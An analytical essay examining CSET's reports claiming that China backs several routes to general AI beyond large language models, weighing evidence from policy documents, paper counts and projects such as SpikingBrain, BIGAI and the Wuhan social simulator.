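# CSET's thesis that China pursues several paths to general AI, not only large language models

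## What does CSET claim about China's route to general AI?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, has published a series of reports on how China hopes to build general AI, meaning AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. CSET argues that China is pursuing several state-backed routes at once, while American companies rely almost entirely on large language models. If those models fall short, CSET argues, China may be better placed to reach general AI by another route.

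William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang co-wrote every report in the series. Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was formerly the CIA's senior expert for China open-source analysis, which relies on published material. Chang is CSET's senior specialist in Chinese science and technology. Daniel Chou, a CSET data scientist, is a regular co-author. Maximilian Riesenhuber, a Georgetown neuroscientist, co-wrote two of the reports, and Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations co-wrote the latest. The group has more expertise in Chinese sources and the brain than in building language models. Riesenhuber's own research includes brain-like AI, one of the alternatives to language models that the group wants governments to take seriously.

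A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is a web of connected simple computing units. The strengths of the connections are called parameters, and an LLM has billions of them or more. Developers train it on huge quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. They now usually train it further to reason in steps, use software tools and handle images. Scaling means improving such a model with more parameters, data and computing power. Hannas and his co-authors question the bet that scaling LLMs, with refinements, will be enough to reach general AI.

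### From the brain to the robot

The series began with neuroscience. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and two colleagues, 2020) studied Chinese work joining brain science to AI. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) drew on that study to describe a state programme with three parts: brain-inspired AI, which borrows from the workings of real neurons; connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring; and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that pass signals between a brain and a computer. Hannas and Chang complained that Western discussion of Chinese AI had missed all this.

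CSET's main official source was the "New Generation AI Development Plan", which China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. The plan has three stages and aims for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Hannas and Chang count 27 uses of the word "brain" in it. Two of its eight categories of basic theory concern brain-like computing and the joining of human and machine intelligence.

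The plan also aims to build China a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI development. Hannas and Chang interpret this phrase as suggesting that a country could use an early lead in AI to make still better AI, until nobody else can compete. But the sentence they quote from the plan does not mention AI that improves itself, and its wording would also fit an ordinary industrial plan.

In July 2022, *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues) widened the subject from the brain to general AI as a whole and described work at about 30 Chinese organisations. A year later, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by the same team, compared Chinese scientists' public claims to be working towards general AI with their published research. It concluded from 850 hand-picked papers that the claims were genuine. It also introduced the potentially misleading term "cognitive AI" for AI that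 aims to reproduce human mental abilities, with or without copying the brain. The paper counts LLMs as an example.

ChatGPT had changed CSET's argument by the next report. In January 2025, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected doubts about LLMs from leading Chinese scientists and warned of an American research "monoculture". In May, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) examined a single city, where Chinese institutes are spreading AI through local industry and building a "social simulator", a computer model of the city's life that is supposed to help govern people and to learn from them. In December, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covered AI that learns by perceiving and acting in a physical or simulated environment, as a robot does, and presented it as possibly the next big phase of Chinese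 AI.

That was still the latest report by Hannas and Chang on CSET's topic page in October 2026. Hannas discussed it on the China Power podcast in February, according to CSET (2026), but he and Chang have not published a later report that covers what LLMs achieved this year.

### The 2022 framework

It was in July 2022 that the authors spelled out what they meant by a route. Starting from the theoretical literature, and from an older classification by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, Hannas and colleagues listed at least five ways to build advanced AI:

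1. Take cues from human behaviour and write algorithms that emulate it. The authors put conventional machine learning here and call it the majority view.
2. Reverse-engineer a human brain, on the assumption that intelligence will emerge from the right structure.
3. Run algorithms fast enough to match the total optimisation that natural selection performed over evolutionary history.
4. Stop treating intelligence as uniquely human, and accept any newly designed system that can achieve a wide range of goals.
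5. Connect people to machines through BCIs, so that the two together reach human goals or surpass them.

CSET concedes that the categories on this list merge in practice. One of them, no longer measuring AI against humans, is a change of definition rather than a method of building AI. Specialists even disagree about whether a complete computer emulation of a brain would count as AI.

For the study of China, they reduced the five to three areas of research: "mainstream" (主流) computation, which covers machine learning and LLMs; brain-inspired (类脑) AI, which includes whole-brain emulation; and BCIs. They justified this division by saying that most Chinese AI scientists support it and that state documents have used it since 2016. Embodied AI, the focus of the December 2025 report, is not a separate area in this division. The alternative they stress most has changed over five years, which is consistent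 with a country exploring widely but also makes the thesis harder to define precisely.

In the framework, Hannas and colleagues wrote that compute-intensive methods that rely on big data are "the main focus of resources and attention" in China as well as in the rest of the world. They gave two Chinese examples. Baidu, the search company, had launched a language model with 260 billion parameters in 2021. Alibaba's research academy had announced one with a trillion, and said it wanted to make it the world's leading general AI model. Hannas and colleagues claim that China is pursuing other paths to general AI in addition to LLMs, not that it has turned away from LLMs.

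### A moving definition

CSET's definition of general AI has changed from report to report. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because it brings in consciousness, emotion and morality, and because it ties the goal to human-level performance. They preferred a looser definition that covers any broadly capable software that functions autonomously in novel circumstances, whether it is less able than a human, about as able, or more able. They argued that the standard Chinese term, 通用人工智能, supports this definition because it puts "general" before "artificial intelligence", and so describes a generalised kind of AI rather than an artificial copy of human general intelligence.

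By January 2025 Hannas and colleagues had raised the bar for general AI to AI that "replicates or exceeds most human cognitive skills", though they still avoided the term AGI. They returned to the term in the title of the Wuhan report, which defines AGI as matching or exceeding human skill at most cognitive operations. In December they described it as having the same cognitive abilities as a human. In a short statement of the thesis published the same year, CSET went further, describing AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains.

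Hannas and Chang have since dismissed the question of wording. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat*, they said that Chinese documents use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and that both sides are talking about "the same endgame". They added that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that Goertzel called AGI. This undoes most of what they had concluded from word order in 2022. Not everyone at CSET seems to agree. CSET translated *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence is not Merely About Technological Competition*, an essay by Zhu, who heads a state-backed Beijing institute. In a note that cites the 2022 report, the translator writes that Chinese authors usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

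A city government that promises to support 通用人工智能 may want versatile software for its factories, or it may want a machine that equals the human mind. Evidence that it wants the software does not prove that it wants the machine. CSET gathered much of its material in 2022 and 2023, when broad capability was enough to count as general AI, but in 2025 it cited that material as evidence of a race towards something much more demanding.

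### Five claims in one

The thesis is easier to test in pieces. It contains at least five claims, and some could be true while others are false.

1. China seriously seeks general AI. This is less settled than the reports make it sound. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes the American policy writer Dean Ball, who said in December 2025 that the Chinese government did not strike him as "that AGI-pilled".
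2. China seeks it by several routes. In CSET's short version, the country invests in "not one but multiple paths to AGI".
3. The Chinese state backs those routes. "Backs" could mean anything from a line in a plan to a large share of the research budget, and the claim is much weaker in the first sense.
4. LLMs alone may not get there. Hannas put it more strongly in July 2025, when Fox News quoted him as saying that human-equivalent AI will not come "just by increasing the parameters". The team had been more careful in 2023, when they called the debate between LLM advocates and their rivals "far from resolved" in CSET's study of cognitive AI.
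5. China could therefore gain an advantage. Hannas and colleagues say only that the difference in research directions "may" give it one. Chang had gone further in The Diplomat's *China's Bid to Lead the World in AI* (2024), where she called Chinese leadership by 2030 "plausible, even probable".

The claim about advantage matters most to policymakers but has the least support. Even if the other four claims are true, China gains an advantage only if at least one of the other routes works or improves LLMs, China is ahead on that route, and other countries are slow to copy it. CSET has not shown that China is ahead. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues said that their study did not address China's future capabilities relative to other nations. The following year the team wrote that comparing China's investment in alternative approaches with efforts elsewhere "would be a useful exercise", but was not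 a goal of CSET's study. The 2022 report also ends with a warning about China's "second mover advantage", its skill at spotting and absorbing foreign inventions. If latecomers can catch up that easily, China would gain less from being first.

### What the authors want done

Hannas and colleagues' oldest request is that the United States monitor Chinese technology properly through open sources. In 2022 they described a prototype "watchboard", a tool that intelligence analysts use to display early signs of a coming event. It is built on a database of Chinese scientists and institutes, which the team filled from Chinese websites, conference programmes and journal records. The tool periodically searches this database, a large corpus of scholarly papers and the news for keywords in Chinese and English, and alerts human analysts to matches so they can judge them. The proposed indicators include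 obvious ones, such as bigger budgets or new buildings, and less obvious ones, such as a prominent researcher dropping out of sight or laboratories starting to breed more monkeys. The watchboard is meant to show who is doing what. It does not measure how close China is to general AI, because there is no agreed scale.

Several of CSET's reasons for wanting the board concern threats, including a Chinese first-mover advantage, the use of AI for political repression and China's poor communication after the outbreak of COVID-19. CSET also wanted the board to guard against panic. It recalls the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, a supposed Soviet lead that did not exist, and argues that accurate data would make a needless arms race less likely and reveal chances to cooperate on safety. CSET says China has run such a system against the United States since 1958 with a staff of a hundred thousand,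 while CSET asked for about a dozen people.

The prototype had two trials, and the team counts the one on Xiamen University as a success. An earlier survey of general AI projects had dropped the university after its "China-Brain Project" ended. Searches in 2021 found a new AI institute there, professors who spoke of general AI, and many joint papers with large technology companies, but no active general AI programme. Hannas and colleagues call this "likely a distinction without a difference", though a warning system is meant to draw this kind of distinction.

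CSET's analysts admit that they failed on Wuhan. In 2020 they noticed a brain-mapping grant of more than $10 million to a professor there, in a field where typical grants were closer to $100,000, but set it aside as an outlier. They then missed the opening of the city's AI computing centre in May 2021. They take this as proof that they need a better system. It also shows how much depends on an analyst's sense of what is unusual. In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues added that someone should benchmark China's claimed achievements, and that allied countries should share the work.

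Hannas and colleagues also want the American government and research institutions to fund several approaches to general AI in place of the LLM monoculture, and CSET later called for "national resources" to support them. Monitoring would be worthwhile even if the thesis were wrong, since monitoring is how anyone would find out. But the case for funding depends on the claim that LLMs may fall short, unless the other approaches are worth having for their own sake.

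## How are the other paths supposed to lead to general AI?

The alternatives to language models that CSET describes are based on different guesses about where general intelligence comes from. China has serious projects of each kind. Several of these projects also include an LLM, which makes them harder to separate from the LLM approach.

### Copying the brain

In an ordinary neural network, nearly every unit passes on a number at every step, and the computer multiplies all those numbers by the connection strengths. A spiking neural network works more like brain tissue. Each artificial neuron adds up its input into a total that gradually decays. It sends out a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total reaches a threshold, and then it resets.

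Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10 and keeps half of its stored charge from one step to the next:

| Step | Left over | New input | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | No spike |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | No spike |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | Spike, then reset to 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No spike |

If the inputs of 6 had come only every other step, the total would never have passed 8 and the neuron would not have fired, so the timing of inputs matters as well as their size. Timing can also drive learning. Under one common rule, a connection grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after.

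The brain is the only proven example of general intelligence, and supporters hope that copying enough of it will reproduce its abilities. Zeng Yi's group pursues this idea at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA), a state institute in Beijing. *BrainCog* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a software platform that supplies neuron models, learning rules and models of brain areas as building blocks. The group used these to build circuits that correspond to 28 areas of the mammalian brain. The circuits learned to play the video game Flappy Bird, composed music and let robots pass a version of the mirror test for self-recognition. In a simulated memory circuit, replacing rodent neurons with human ones improved recall of images with the wiring unchanged.

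These are mostly separate models for separate tasks. Zeng and colleagues also present an engine called BORN, meant to show how the parts can work together. But a collection of specialised circuits is still some way from a single system that can handle any task.

Other groups build neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and can stay idle until a spike arrives. Tsinghua University's Center for Brain-Inspired Computing Research (CBICR), whose stated aim is artificial general intelligence, announced one called Tianjic in 2019. It runs both ordinary and spiking neural networks, and the team demonstrated it on a self-driving bicycle, according to CBICR's *Research and development of the first heterogeneous fusion neuromorphic computer*. A 2022 successor, TianjicX, controlled a robot that played the cat in a game of cat and mouse. Tsinghua University (2026) says the chip responded faster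 than a small Nvidia computer when running several networks at once.

Zhejiang University has focused on scale. In August 2025 it unveiled Darwin Monkey, a machine with 960 chips and more than 2 billion artificial spiking neurons, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). It draws about 2,000 watts, roughly as much as a kettle. The developers said it could reason, write and solve mathematical problems, but Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* adds that it did so with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM company. These demonstrations therefore show that the hardware can run an LLM, but not that its neurons learned to reason.

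A newer chip, from July 2026, solves the equations that describe how brain-like systems change over time. A team from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed it to store data and calculate in the same place, and it finishes each step in 2.12 milliseconds. The state-run Guangming Daily, in *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), reports that it is 50 to 478 times as fast as a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, on tasks such as reconstructing the folded surface of the brain. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) identifies that GPU as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Yang Yuchao, who led the work, thinks machines will need such systems to model the physical world in real time, but the uses he describes are medical, including guidance during surgery and early screening for Alzheimer's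 disease.

Much of the current enthusiasm for brain-inspired hardware has little to do with general AI. At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, Alois Knoll of the Technical University of Munich asked whether the world could afford the electricity for billions of humanoid robots that rely on today's computing. Wei (魏, 2026) writes in *WRC2026* that brain-inspired computing is entering robots through perception and low-level control. This would reduce the electricity robots use for those functions, whatever system does their reasoning.

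### A spiking model made from a language model

CASIA's SpikingBrain models are the best test of whether brain-inspired AI can compete with LLMs, because they can be tested on the same questions as LLMs. Xu Bo, CASIA's director, called the first version a "non-transformer path" for AI, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. The transformer is the design behind nearly all LLMs.

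But CASIA built SpikingBrain from an existing LLM, not from spiking neurons. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe how they reused the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, changed how the model handles long texts, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, or pieces of text. That is roughly 2% of what a comparable model needs when trained from scratch. Xu is right that the 7-billion-parameter version no longer has a standard transformer design, but most of its knowledge came from a model that does.

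The spikes are also less brain-like than the name suggests. The team dropped the leak and let the threshold vary with the average size of the signals. For example, signals of 4, 0, −2 and 2 have an average size of 2, ignoring the minus sign. With a threshold of 2, they become spike counts of 2, 0, −1 and 1, where a negative count stands for inhibition. A neuromorphic chip could spread each count over time as separate pulses and skip the zeros, replacing multiplication with addition. On a GPU, the model handles the counts as ordinary whole numbers and produces no pulses.

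The latest measured results are from April 2026, when Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) reported in *SpikingBrain2.0* that they had converted a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B. The conversion, including a version that handles images, took less than 7,000 GPU hours. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the converted model scored 69.1 and the original scored 72.5. The gap was much larger in hard mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the converted model's reasoning version solved 23% of the problems and Qwen's solved 73%. Pan and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of equally hard training problems. Further training with the Qwen reasoning model as the teacher raised the converted model's score to 43%.

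With an input of 4 million tokens, SpikingBrain2.0 begins its answer about ten times sooner than the original. It is faster because most of its layers keep a compressed summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The spikes are meant to save power, and in a simulation of a suitable chip they cut power use by 46.5% compared with ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, with a small loss of accuracy. This is useful engineering, and it might help China do more with limited computing power. But it is weak evidence for a separate route to general AI, because the conversion preserved most of an LLM's abilities and added no new kind of ability.

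### Connecting the brain to a machine

A brain-computer interface (BCI) picks up the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull, and software translates them into commands. BCIs could contribute to general AI in two different ways.

Scientists can use BCIs to develop brain-inspired AI. They record a brain at work, find out how it processes information, and use what they learn to design better AI. CASIA's research on how the brain encodes what it sees could serve this purpose. If the method succeeds, the resulting software would run without a BCI.

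The more ambitious idea is to enhance people. Wu Zhaohui, a former vice minister of science, wants to combine the brain's perception and ability to learn with a machine's storage and computing power. Hannas and colleagues found that NeuraMatrix, a company Tsinghua University incubated in 2019, had that goal. Developers of other Chinese BCI projects usually talked about helping disabled people, but NeuraMatrix openly aimed to increase healthy people's mental powers by "effectively merging human and artificial intelligence". Yu Shan, a CASIA researcher, also expected BCIs to eventually expand the brain's functions.

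A person connected to a machine through a BCI counts as general AI only under a broad definition. The person already has general intelligence, so the pair would have it too, even if the machine were very ordinary. CSET's 2022 framework included BCIs by treating artificially enhanced human intelligence as part of AI's future. But the same report required general AI to function autonomously, and a machine that depends on its user's brain does not. CSET's 2025 definitions are stricter, and BCIs fit them even less well.

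The field is also still focused on medical uses. At a conference in Beijing in November 2026, Luo Minmin, who directs the Chinese Institute for Brain Research, suggested that moving a cursor by thought may not be what people with severe spinal injuries want most. Proving lasting benefit to patients may be the industry's hardest challenge, according to *China’s Brain-Computer Interface Ambitions Meet the Test of Reality* (2026), an article from the state-run China Economic Net. Making healthy people measurably cleverer is much harder.

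### Zhu Songchun's "small data, big tasks"

An embodied AI system learns in a loop by sensing its surroundings, choosing an action, and adjusting to the result. Hannas and colleagues list several theoretical advantages: the world is an almost endless source of new data, the system can correct its mistakes against physical reality, and networked robots can share what each one learns.

Zhu Songchun has turned this into a full programme at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which he heads. He worked on computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020. His slogan is "small data, big tasks" (小数据,大任务). He wants AI to learn from few examples while carrying out large, varied tasks that need perception, reasoning and action together. LLMs, by contrast, are trained on enormous quantities of text for one small task, prediction.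 A child who has handled a few cups can fetch one, fill it and use another to trap a spider, because she understands what a cup can do. Zhu expects generality to come from this sort of understanding.

He sets three requirements for a general AI. It must be able to perform an unlimited range of tasks, not just a list fixed in advance. It must generate tasks for itself, for example by noticing a spill and deciding to wipe it up. And it must be driven by values, because an agent with no instructions can generate such a task only if it has some reason to prefer a clean floor.

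BIGAI proposed the Tong Test in 2023 to measure progress towards such an agent. The name comes from the first character of 通用, "general". The test places an AI in a simulated world of objects and people, where the software can keep producing new tasks, and grades its abilities and values on five levels. This avoids one weakness of ordinary exams, which developers can train for once they know the questions. But the test is built on BIGAI's theory of intelligence, so a system that could do any office job but had no real or simulated body would have trouble taking it.

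Robot makers usually publish narrower measurements. CSET's December 2025 report credits NAVIAI-i2, a humanoid robot from Zhejiang, with a precision of 0.1 millimetres. That is valuable on a production line, but a very precise machine may still be able to do only one job. Hannas and colleagues accept that it is hard to tell how well Chinese systems transfer skills from simulation to the real world, and that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI".

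### Wuhan as a test bed

CSET's most dramatic example of embodiment is the city of Wuhan. In May 2021 CASIA, Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into local industry and science. In November 2022 a Peking University institute opened in the same zone, with Zhu as its chief scientist. In October 2024 Zhu presented the institute's "large-scale social simulator", then in version 1.0. Software agents represent people in a three-dimensional model of society, and planners are supposed to test policies on the agents before applying them to the public. According to Hannas and colleagues, the AI is meant to develop into general AI by learning from the city.

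Some of this exists. Wuhan's AI computing centre had quadrupled its capacity by September 2024 and reportedly served 300 companies. It hosts Zidong Taichu, a CASIA model that works with text, images and other data and is claimed to have 100 billion parameters. The simulator's developers said in June 2024 that its basic platform was complete, and in March 2025 the head of a BIGAI laboratory described a virtual society with millions of people.

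Zhu said the simulator "accurately deduces" how a society develops, and his colleagues said it would forecast the long-term effects of policy. CSET reports no test of those forecasts against what later happened in Wuhan. Its detailed evidence on the simulator ends in spring 2025. In its December report, CSET calls Wuhan the starting point for a nationwide system but adds no results. It is unclear whether the simulator now guides decisions in the city or remains a demonstration.

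It is also unclear what in Wuhan is supposed to become generally intelligent. A simulator is an environment, and even a very good model of traffic and public opinion would not be a mind. The agents inside it might learn general skills, but only if their artificial society resembles the real one closely enough. The industrial half of the project centres on a large model, the kind of system Wuhan is meant to offer an alternative to. CSET also points to AgentSociety, a related social simulator that 16 researchers at Tsinghua University published in February 2025, but its simulated citizens run on LLMs.

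### Whose values?

Zhu presents built-in values partly as a safety measure. A machine that chooses its own tasks could choose harmful ones, so he wants human values to guide it from the start. Hannas and colleagues think developers also build in values to protect the priorities of the Chinese Communist Party, so that whatever the AI learns and produces will suit the Party's needs.

These accounts are compatible. The same mechanism could make an AI protect human life or suppress criticism, depending on who chooses the values. CSET's strongest evidence for political control comes from the developers' descriptions of the simulator's uses. Zhu mentioned early warning for "social governance" and monitoring the population's movement. CSET has less evidence about the values inside the software. It infers these mainly from the reach of state ideology in China, which makes its reading plausible but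 doesn't show which values the simulator's agents were given. CSET also sees a hint of censorship in the Tsinghua team's study of how inflammatory messages spread, though social scientists in any country might study that.

Zhu plays down any connection with the "city brain" systems that Chinese authorities use for surveillance. Even if he is sincere, his safety argument has a gap, because an AI that faithfully follows its built-in values is only as safe as the people who choose them. Wuhan's residents have no obvious say in that choice.

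### When is a hybrid still an alternative?

Many Chinese scientists support more than one path. Huang Tiejun founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that works on both large models and brain simulation. He names three paths: "information models" that rely on big data and computing power, embodied models, and brain emulation. He believes integrating large models with the physical world can produce general AI. Yao Qizhi, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, called embodied general AI "the next step of large language models".

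Robots are one example of this integration. A large model serves as the "brain", which interprets a request such as "clear the table", recognises the objects and plans the steps. A smaller skill model, which Chinese engineers call the "cerebellum" after the part of the brain that coordinates movement, turns each step into motion. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, who heads a major Chinese research consortium, says that an LLM "can serve as the brain of the robot". One Shenzhen company lets customers choose which LLM runs its humanoid.

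A fair test of such a hybrid is where its general ability comes from. If LLMs turned out to be a dead end, BrainCog and Zhu's theory would be unaffected, because neither depends on them. SpikingBrain would lose the source of its knowledge, and Darwin Monkey would lose the model behind its best-known demonstrations. A robot that uses an LLM to interpret instructions could still balance and grip objects, but it would no longer understand requests. The projects that depend least on LLMs have also shown the least general ability.

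That standard may be too harsh on robots. A model that keeps learning from its own actions could pick up knowledge of cause and effect that no amount of text would have given it, and the hybrid would then overcome a limit of its LLM. Such a robot would be an alternative to scaling text models alone, though not to LLMs. Sometimes CSET claims only this much, as when its Wuhan report says that large statistical models may be "only a component" of a different solution. But if adding a body and experience to an LLM is enough to make a separate path, that path is hardly unique to China. Hannas and colleagues write that Western scientists, too, increasingly see embodied AI as a promising successor to today's models.

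## Does the evidence show that China backs several paths?

CSET bases its claim that the Chinese state backs several routes to general AI mainly on policy documents and counts of research papers. These sources leave little doubt that researchers are working on each route and that officials approve. They reveal much less about how China divides its money, computing power and staff.

### What officials have promised

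In May 2023 Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI. Four of them cover the algorithms, training data and evaluation of large models, and the software and hardware the models run on. Another, on "new paths", covers embodied and brain-inspired AI. In Hannas and colleagues' translation, the city wanted to develop "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", which means its officials already counted large models as general AI.

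The city was also more concrete about large models than about brain-inspired AI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, lists plans to pool computing power from several clouds, create open training datasets and fund research on large-model algorithms. For brain-inspired AI, the city promised to "support the exploration" of how neurons connect and process information.

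Wu Zhaohui came closest to stating CSET's thesis. According to Hannas and colleagues, he said in March 2024 that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways", including embodied AI, groups of cooperating machines and human-machine hybrids. His statement was one official's opinion and came with no budget.

Calls for research proposals are better evidence, because they lead to grants. In January 2025 the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research, invited proposals on "humanlike cognitive learning" and on how embodied agents make decisions in complex physical surroundings. The industry ministry issued similar guidelines for robot projects in July 2024. Hannas and colleagues list both in their December 2025 report but do not say how much money was available.

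Support reached the top of the Party in October 2025, when the Central Committee, at its Fourth Plenum, named embodied AI and BCIs among a handful of technologies for faster development. The government based its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on the Party's proposals and published it in March 2026.

Two passages in the Five-Year Plan matter most here. In a chapter on industry, the government says it wants BCIs and embodied AI to become new sources of economic growth, along with hydrogen, nuclear fusion and 6G mobile networks. It also promises to explore "diverse technical routes" (多元技术路线) in these industries, a general policy that applies to fusion as much as to AI. In a chapter on computing, the government encourages work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI and swarms of cooperating machines, and promises to "explore paths" for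 developing general AI. In the next sentence, it promotes both general-purpose large models and specialised industry models.

Neither passage sets a budget for any route. The plan aims to increase national research and development spending by at least 7% a year, but that target covers every field. For BCIs, the English translation by Euclera lists tasks to develop better electrodes, chips and decoding software for treating brain disease, rehabilitation and health monitoring. The state is therefore backing the devices for medicine, and nothing in the list concerns merging human and machine intelligence.

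Some large figures in these documents are targets for an industry's size, but they can also be mistaken for government budgets. In February 2025, for example, the city of Beijing set a goal of 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion).

The strongest sign of material support is BIGAI. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed its founding in 2020, and in October 2022 it became the host of China's only national key laboratory of general AI, according to CSET. By giving a laboratory to Zhu, one of the country's bluntest critics of LLMs, the state has gone beyond mentioning alternatives in a plan.

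### What the paper counts can show

CSET has also searched the scientific literature several times, with a different design each time:

| Report | What CSET looked for | How it chose the papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Work on abilities that general AI would need, 2018–2022 | Keyword searches in twelve topics, searches for particular authors and institutes, then expert selection | 850 papers |
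| January 2025 | Work on general AI and LLMs, from 2021 | Keyword and web searches, then expert selection | 78 found, 63 kept, 24 highlighted |
| December 2025 | Embodied AI, January 2022 to September 2025 | Five search terms in titles and abstracts | Steady growth from spring 2023; Tsinghua leads with 43 papers |

The twelve topics of 2023 ranged from artificial emotion to brain-like chips. The team scored the first papers it found, giving two points for an expert's approval and one each for a good journal, state funding, many citations and many downloads. It then looked for more work by anyone who had written a paper with three points or more. It also discarded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and face recognition.

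CSET acknowledges that the collection does not represent Chinese AI research in general, that routine applied work "overshadowed" the kind it was looking for, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the experts' choices. The 850 papers show that Chinese scientists work on all twelve topics, but not what share of Chinese AI research this is. CSET did not run the same search on American papers, so the collection can't show whether China does more of this work than the United States. An American collection built in the same way would probably be large too.

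Some of the study's supporting evidence is also circular. The team searched for papers on the websites of Chinese AI institutes and for papers by leading scientists it had identified in earlier research. It then treated those scientists' prominence in the collection as further support for China's claims.

The 2023 report overstates the share of papers that came from five institutions in Beijing. CSET puts it at 70%, or 587 papers, by adding the institutions' separate totals: 153 for Peking University, 152 for CASIA, 139 for Tsinghua, 104 for the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and 39 for BIGAI. But the report also says that the collection covers 370 Chinese institutions with an average of 3.9 papers each. That makes about 1,440 pairings of a paper with an institution, from only 850 papers, so a paper whose authors have several affiliations is counted several times. Xu Bo, for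 example, holds posts at both CASIA and the university, and a paper on which he listed both would add two to the 587. The five institutions have about 41% of the pairings. Their share of the actual papers must be below 70%, but it can't be calculated from the published totals. Beijing is still clearly ahead of other cities.

Institutions are also hard to sort by route. CSET's 2022 list put BIGAI under mainstream computation, although Zhu rejects the mainstream. It put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, well known for its large models, under brain-inspired AI.

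In the narrower January 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues examined whether Chinese researchers were looking for alternatives because of the faults of LLMs, and they published the titles of the 24 papers that they thought showed this best. Some fit well, such as one Zhu co-wrote on what LLMs lack as a path to general AI and one Xu co-wrote on a brain-inspired way to stop neural networks from forgetting old skills when they learn new ones. But others are ordinary LLM research, such as a study of more efficient fine-tuning, a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt, and a method for controlling what a model writes, co-written by Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu. Researchers who fix the faults of LLMs may be making the alternatives less necessary. One paper on the list is about how ChatGPT opens up new research in economics. Zhu and his collaborators wrote at least six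 of the 24 papers, a quarter of the list.

Brain-computer interfaces are the clearest case of a field with many papers but little connection to general AI. CSET found 4,078 papers on them by Chinese authors and said that only a few focused specifically on general AI. Counting them all as work on a path to general AI would badly overstate the effort.

For embodied AI, Hannas and colleagues counted papers that used the term in Chinese or English, and removed duplicates. This method is easier to reproduce than expert selection, but the count can rise either because researchers do more robotics or because they start calling it embodied AI. The count peaked in the second quarter of 2025, just after Premier Li Qiang first included embodied AI in the government's annual work report, which gave scientists seeking grants that spring good reason to use the term.

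### Does Beijing want AGI at all?

Much of the argument over what Beijing wants depends on how to translate 通用人工智能. Johnson points out that the term already appeared in the 2017 plan, in a phrase about mathematical models. It appears again in the new Five-Year Plan, which the consultancy Trivium China called the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI (*15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda*, 2026). Three months later, Lu wrote that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI" (*A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026). Trivium and Lu can both be right only if they translate the term differently.

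Qian thinks the term's meaning has changed. She argues that in 2017 it could safely mean general-purpose AI, but the new plan mentions it separately from general-purpose large models, so it must now mean something more. The two sentences do make that distinction, but a government that saw large models as one of several tools for building versatile software would write the same sentences. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum, adds that the goal takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

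Official targets support the view that China puts applications first. The State Council's "AI+" guidelines, issued in August 2025, aim for over 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. According to CSET's summary of opinion articles they wrote that summer, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, criticised America's narrow focus on AGI and praised China for applying AI throughout society. Qian notes that AGI is missing from the Five-Year Plan's summary. She suspects that officials who support embodied AI are thinking about a shrinking workforce, not about robots that improve themselves. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has also said that China focuses on applying AI to practical development problems.

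CSET replied that China's work on embodied AI serves both the economy and the search for AGI, because a robot in a factory earns money and also gathers experience it can learn from. Hannas and colleagues add that commercial work can fund research. Under a scheme called "one body, two wings" (一体两翼), income from medical treatments funds brain research aimed at advanced AI and at enhancing human thought.

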